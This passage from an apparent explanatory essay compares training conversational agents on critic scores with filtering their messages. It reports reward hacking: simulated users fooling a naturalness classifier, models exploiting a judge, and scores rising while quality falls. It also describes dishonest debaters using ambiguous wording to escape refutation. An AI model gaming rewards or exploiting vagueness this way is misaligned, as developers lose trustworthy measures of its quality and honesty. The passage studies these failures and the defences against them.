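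This judge didn't score consistency, and the model trained on its scores became wordy rather than vague. Scoring replies for completeness probably encouraged this, since a longer reply is more likely to include the information the judge checks for. A reward that punishes only contradictions would instead encourage the model to say less, or in the extreme case nothing. *SteerDuplex* (2026), which trains speech models to converse in real time, found that some rewards, used alone, allowed empty or unresponsive speech. Combining the rewards helped, though 4 of 96 sampled outputs were still empty.

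A reward for consistent reasoning can also leave a model free to write in ways that are harder to check. In *CLARity* (2025), models answering multiple-choice questions were first rewarded for discussing each option separately. When the developers dropped that reward and kept one for consistency, the models gradually went back to discussing the options as a whole, before the trend levelled off. The developers regard this as useful flexibility, and it may be, but they had rewarded separate discussion because a critic can miss faults in reasoning that isn't laid out clearly.

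### Rewards for more than consistency

More recent systems try to prevent these problems by rewarding several things at once. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0, a model that plays a person asking an AI assistant for help. It receives a goal and earns

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

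Coverage is the share of the goal's requirements that the simulated user mentions. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the conversation as a real person's, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after mentioning every requirement and subtracts 0.2 if they end it too early. Quality is 0 if the user repeats an earlier message word for word, copies the goal or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise.

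Suppose the goal is to plan a trip with five requirements. A user who mentions all five, sounds natural and then stops scores 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. A vague user who mentions two and then stops scores 0.4 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.2. A user who mentions all five but repeats a message verbatim scores 0. Vagueness now lowers the score, but a speaker can still avoid the repetition penalty by rephrasing.

In early experiments, the simulated user learned to fool a fixed naturalness classifier within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulated user's latest conversations, so a trick works only until the next update.

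By the paper's automatic measures, 46.2 per cent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were both faithful to the goal and natural, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. A conversation counted as natural if it passed just one of three detectors. Coverage checks only that the simulated user mentions each requirement, so a user who asks for a hotel by the sea and later for one in the mountains could get full credit for the first request. The reward would need a separate term for contradictions.

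*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) addresses rigidity more directly. Its system, CORE, keeps a record of a persona and decides whether each new piece of evidence should change the record, wait for confirmation or have no effect. It also chooses between replying and asking for clarification. The reward has separate terms for updating the record correctly, staying faithful to it, replying well and asking for clarification when appropriate. A similar reward could give Dana's assistant credit for correcting a misread calendar and none for an unexplained reversal. Unlike the simple consistency scores, this approach requires someone to label which changes are warranted.

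Researchers have also tried to make the scores harder to exploit. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation and found that yes-or-no verdicts and comparison with a reference answer made rewards significantly more robust. Gandhi and colleagues also used reference answers, but their model still exploited the judge, so a reference isn't sufficient protection. The judge's small size may have contributed. *CLARity* warns that very small models make poor critics because they fail to detect inconsistencies, and that somewhat larger ones can still mistake a plausible shortcut for sound reasoning.

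In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained only on a reward model's scores for counselling and creative writing kept scoring higher even after their results on separate quality tests began to fall. Adding penalties that changed during training let quality improve for much longer. Developers can detect the problem the same way, by tracking a second measure that is not part of the reward.

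Nearly all of this work concerns simulated people. *CustomerSim* (2026) notes that research on reinforcement learning for personas has mostly involved fictional characters and games rather than practical tasks. An assistant's consistency also depends on facts outside its persona, such as the events in Tom's calendar.

### Training compared with filtering

Training a speaker takes more computation at first than filtering its messages, but less later. For each role, Abdulhai and colleagues needed two to three days on two graphics processors to generate and score the conversations, then about ten hours on three to five processors for PPO, or roughly 130 to 190 processor-hours in total. After training, each message takes no more computation than before. A filter doesn't require training the speaker, but it runs on every message, and the guard against empty promises called a large model at least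 twice per reply. Training therefore suits an agent that sends many messages in a stable role. If the agent's tools or rules change every month, updating a filter takes less computation than retraining the speaker.

The two methods can also catch different faults. During training, a critic can look at the complete log and penalise a promise that the agent later broke. A filter can't do this because it checks each message before it goes out. Training can also teach an agent to speak up when silence would mislead, if the reward covers silence. However, a filter can consult today's calendar and the current list of tools, while a trained speaker has only its habits and whatever its prompt contains. Those habits may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. Training also doesn't remove every fault, since the critic still rejected nearly one in ten of the trained patient's lines.

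The largest difference between using a critic as a filter and training on its scores is the effect of the critic's mistakes. When a filter wrongly rejects an honest correction, the agent loses one draft, and a developer can find the rejection in the log and change the rule. But a speaker trained on scores that wrongly penalise honest corrections thousands of times stops making them, and the developer has to retrain it. The main risk comes from systematic errors, because random ones partly cancel out over many examples.

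Picking the highest-scoring draft also favours drafts that the critic overrates, especially when there are many to choose from. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer that ranked above 99.8 per cent of all scored responses, apparently because it was long and set out in steps. But this kind of filter can only select mistakes that are already in the drafts, while training makes the speaker produce more of the mistakes that the critic scores highly.

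If a speaker has been trained on a critic's scores, the same critic will catch few of the speaker's remaining faults when used as a filter at run time. Training removes the faults that the critic recognises, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it misses. A developer who wants both training and filtering should use a different critic at run time.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the speaker

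Research on debate offers a way to hold a vague speaker to one meaning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two agents argue about a question in short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In 2019, researchers tried out debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could escape refutation by using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later.

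For instance, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If its opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the total counts 5 twice.

The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. For example, the opponent can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy has no information about which claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If the answer is no, the second claim is false, because only 7 remains. If the answer is yes, and another answer shows that the first range also includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the total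 is wrong. If different copies answer differently, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency.

People can't be copied, so the human debaters had to approximate this by going back to an earlier round in good faith. An AI system's developers can restore its earlier context exactly. *SPASM* (2026) does something similar to measure how far a model drifts from its persona. Before each turn, it asks the model a fixed set of questions in a separate call, so the questions don't influence the conversation, and compares the answers with those from the start.

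A critic could use this on Dana's assistant, whose statement "I'll take care of Thursday" is too vague to contradict much. The critic could restore several copies of the assistant to the moment before it wrote this, add the sentence, and ask each copy whether the sentence means sending Tom an invitation. If they all say yes, the critic can record a definite promise and later check whether the assistant kept it. If they disagree, the sentence had no settled meaning, and the reward can be lower. None of the training experiments described here used such a reward, although the Q&A score of Abdulhai and colleagues is similar.

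Cross-examination has several problems. A copy can answer evasively. In a debate, the opponent can quote the evasion to stop the debater from relying on the claim, but in ordinary conversation vagueness goes unpenalized unless the reward penalizes it. Honest copies may also disagree about an obscure question. An earlier copy can't know what happened later, so if it says Tom is free but he has since accepted another meeting, its answer doesn't make the assistant's current statement wrong. And all the copies may misread the calendar in the same way. The critic should therefore ask copies what a sentence meant and look up the facts elsewhere.

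Training might also be unstable. A debater benefits if its copies agree with one another in ways its opponent can't predict, and the researchers suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would want to switch.

They also couldn't deal with arguments too large for either debater to understand. A dishonest debater can present a long calculation with an error somewhere in it, and an opponent who can't find the error doesn't know which step to question. The dishonest debater may then answer every question under cross-examination clearly and consistently, even though the conclusion is false. Debate researchers have since outlined a protocol that they believe avoids this problem, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities fed into a calculation don't greatly alter its result.
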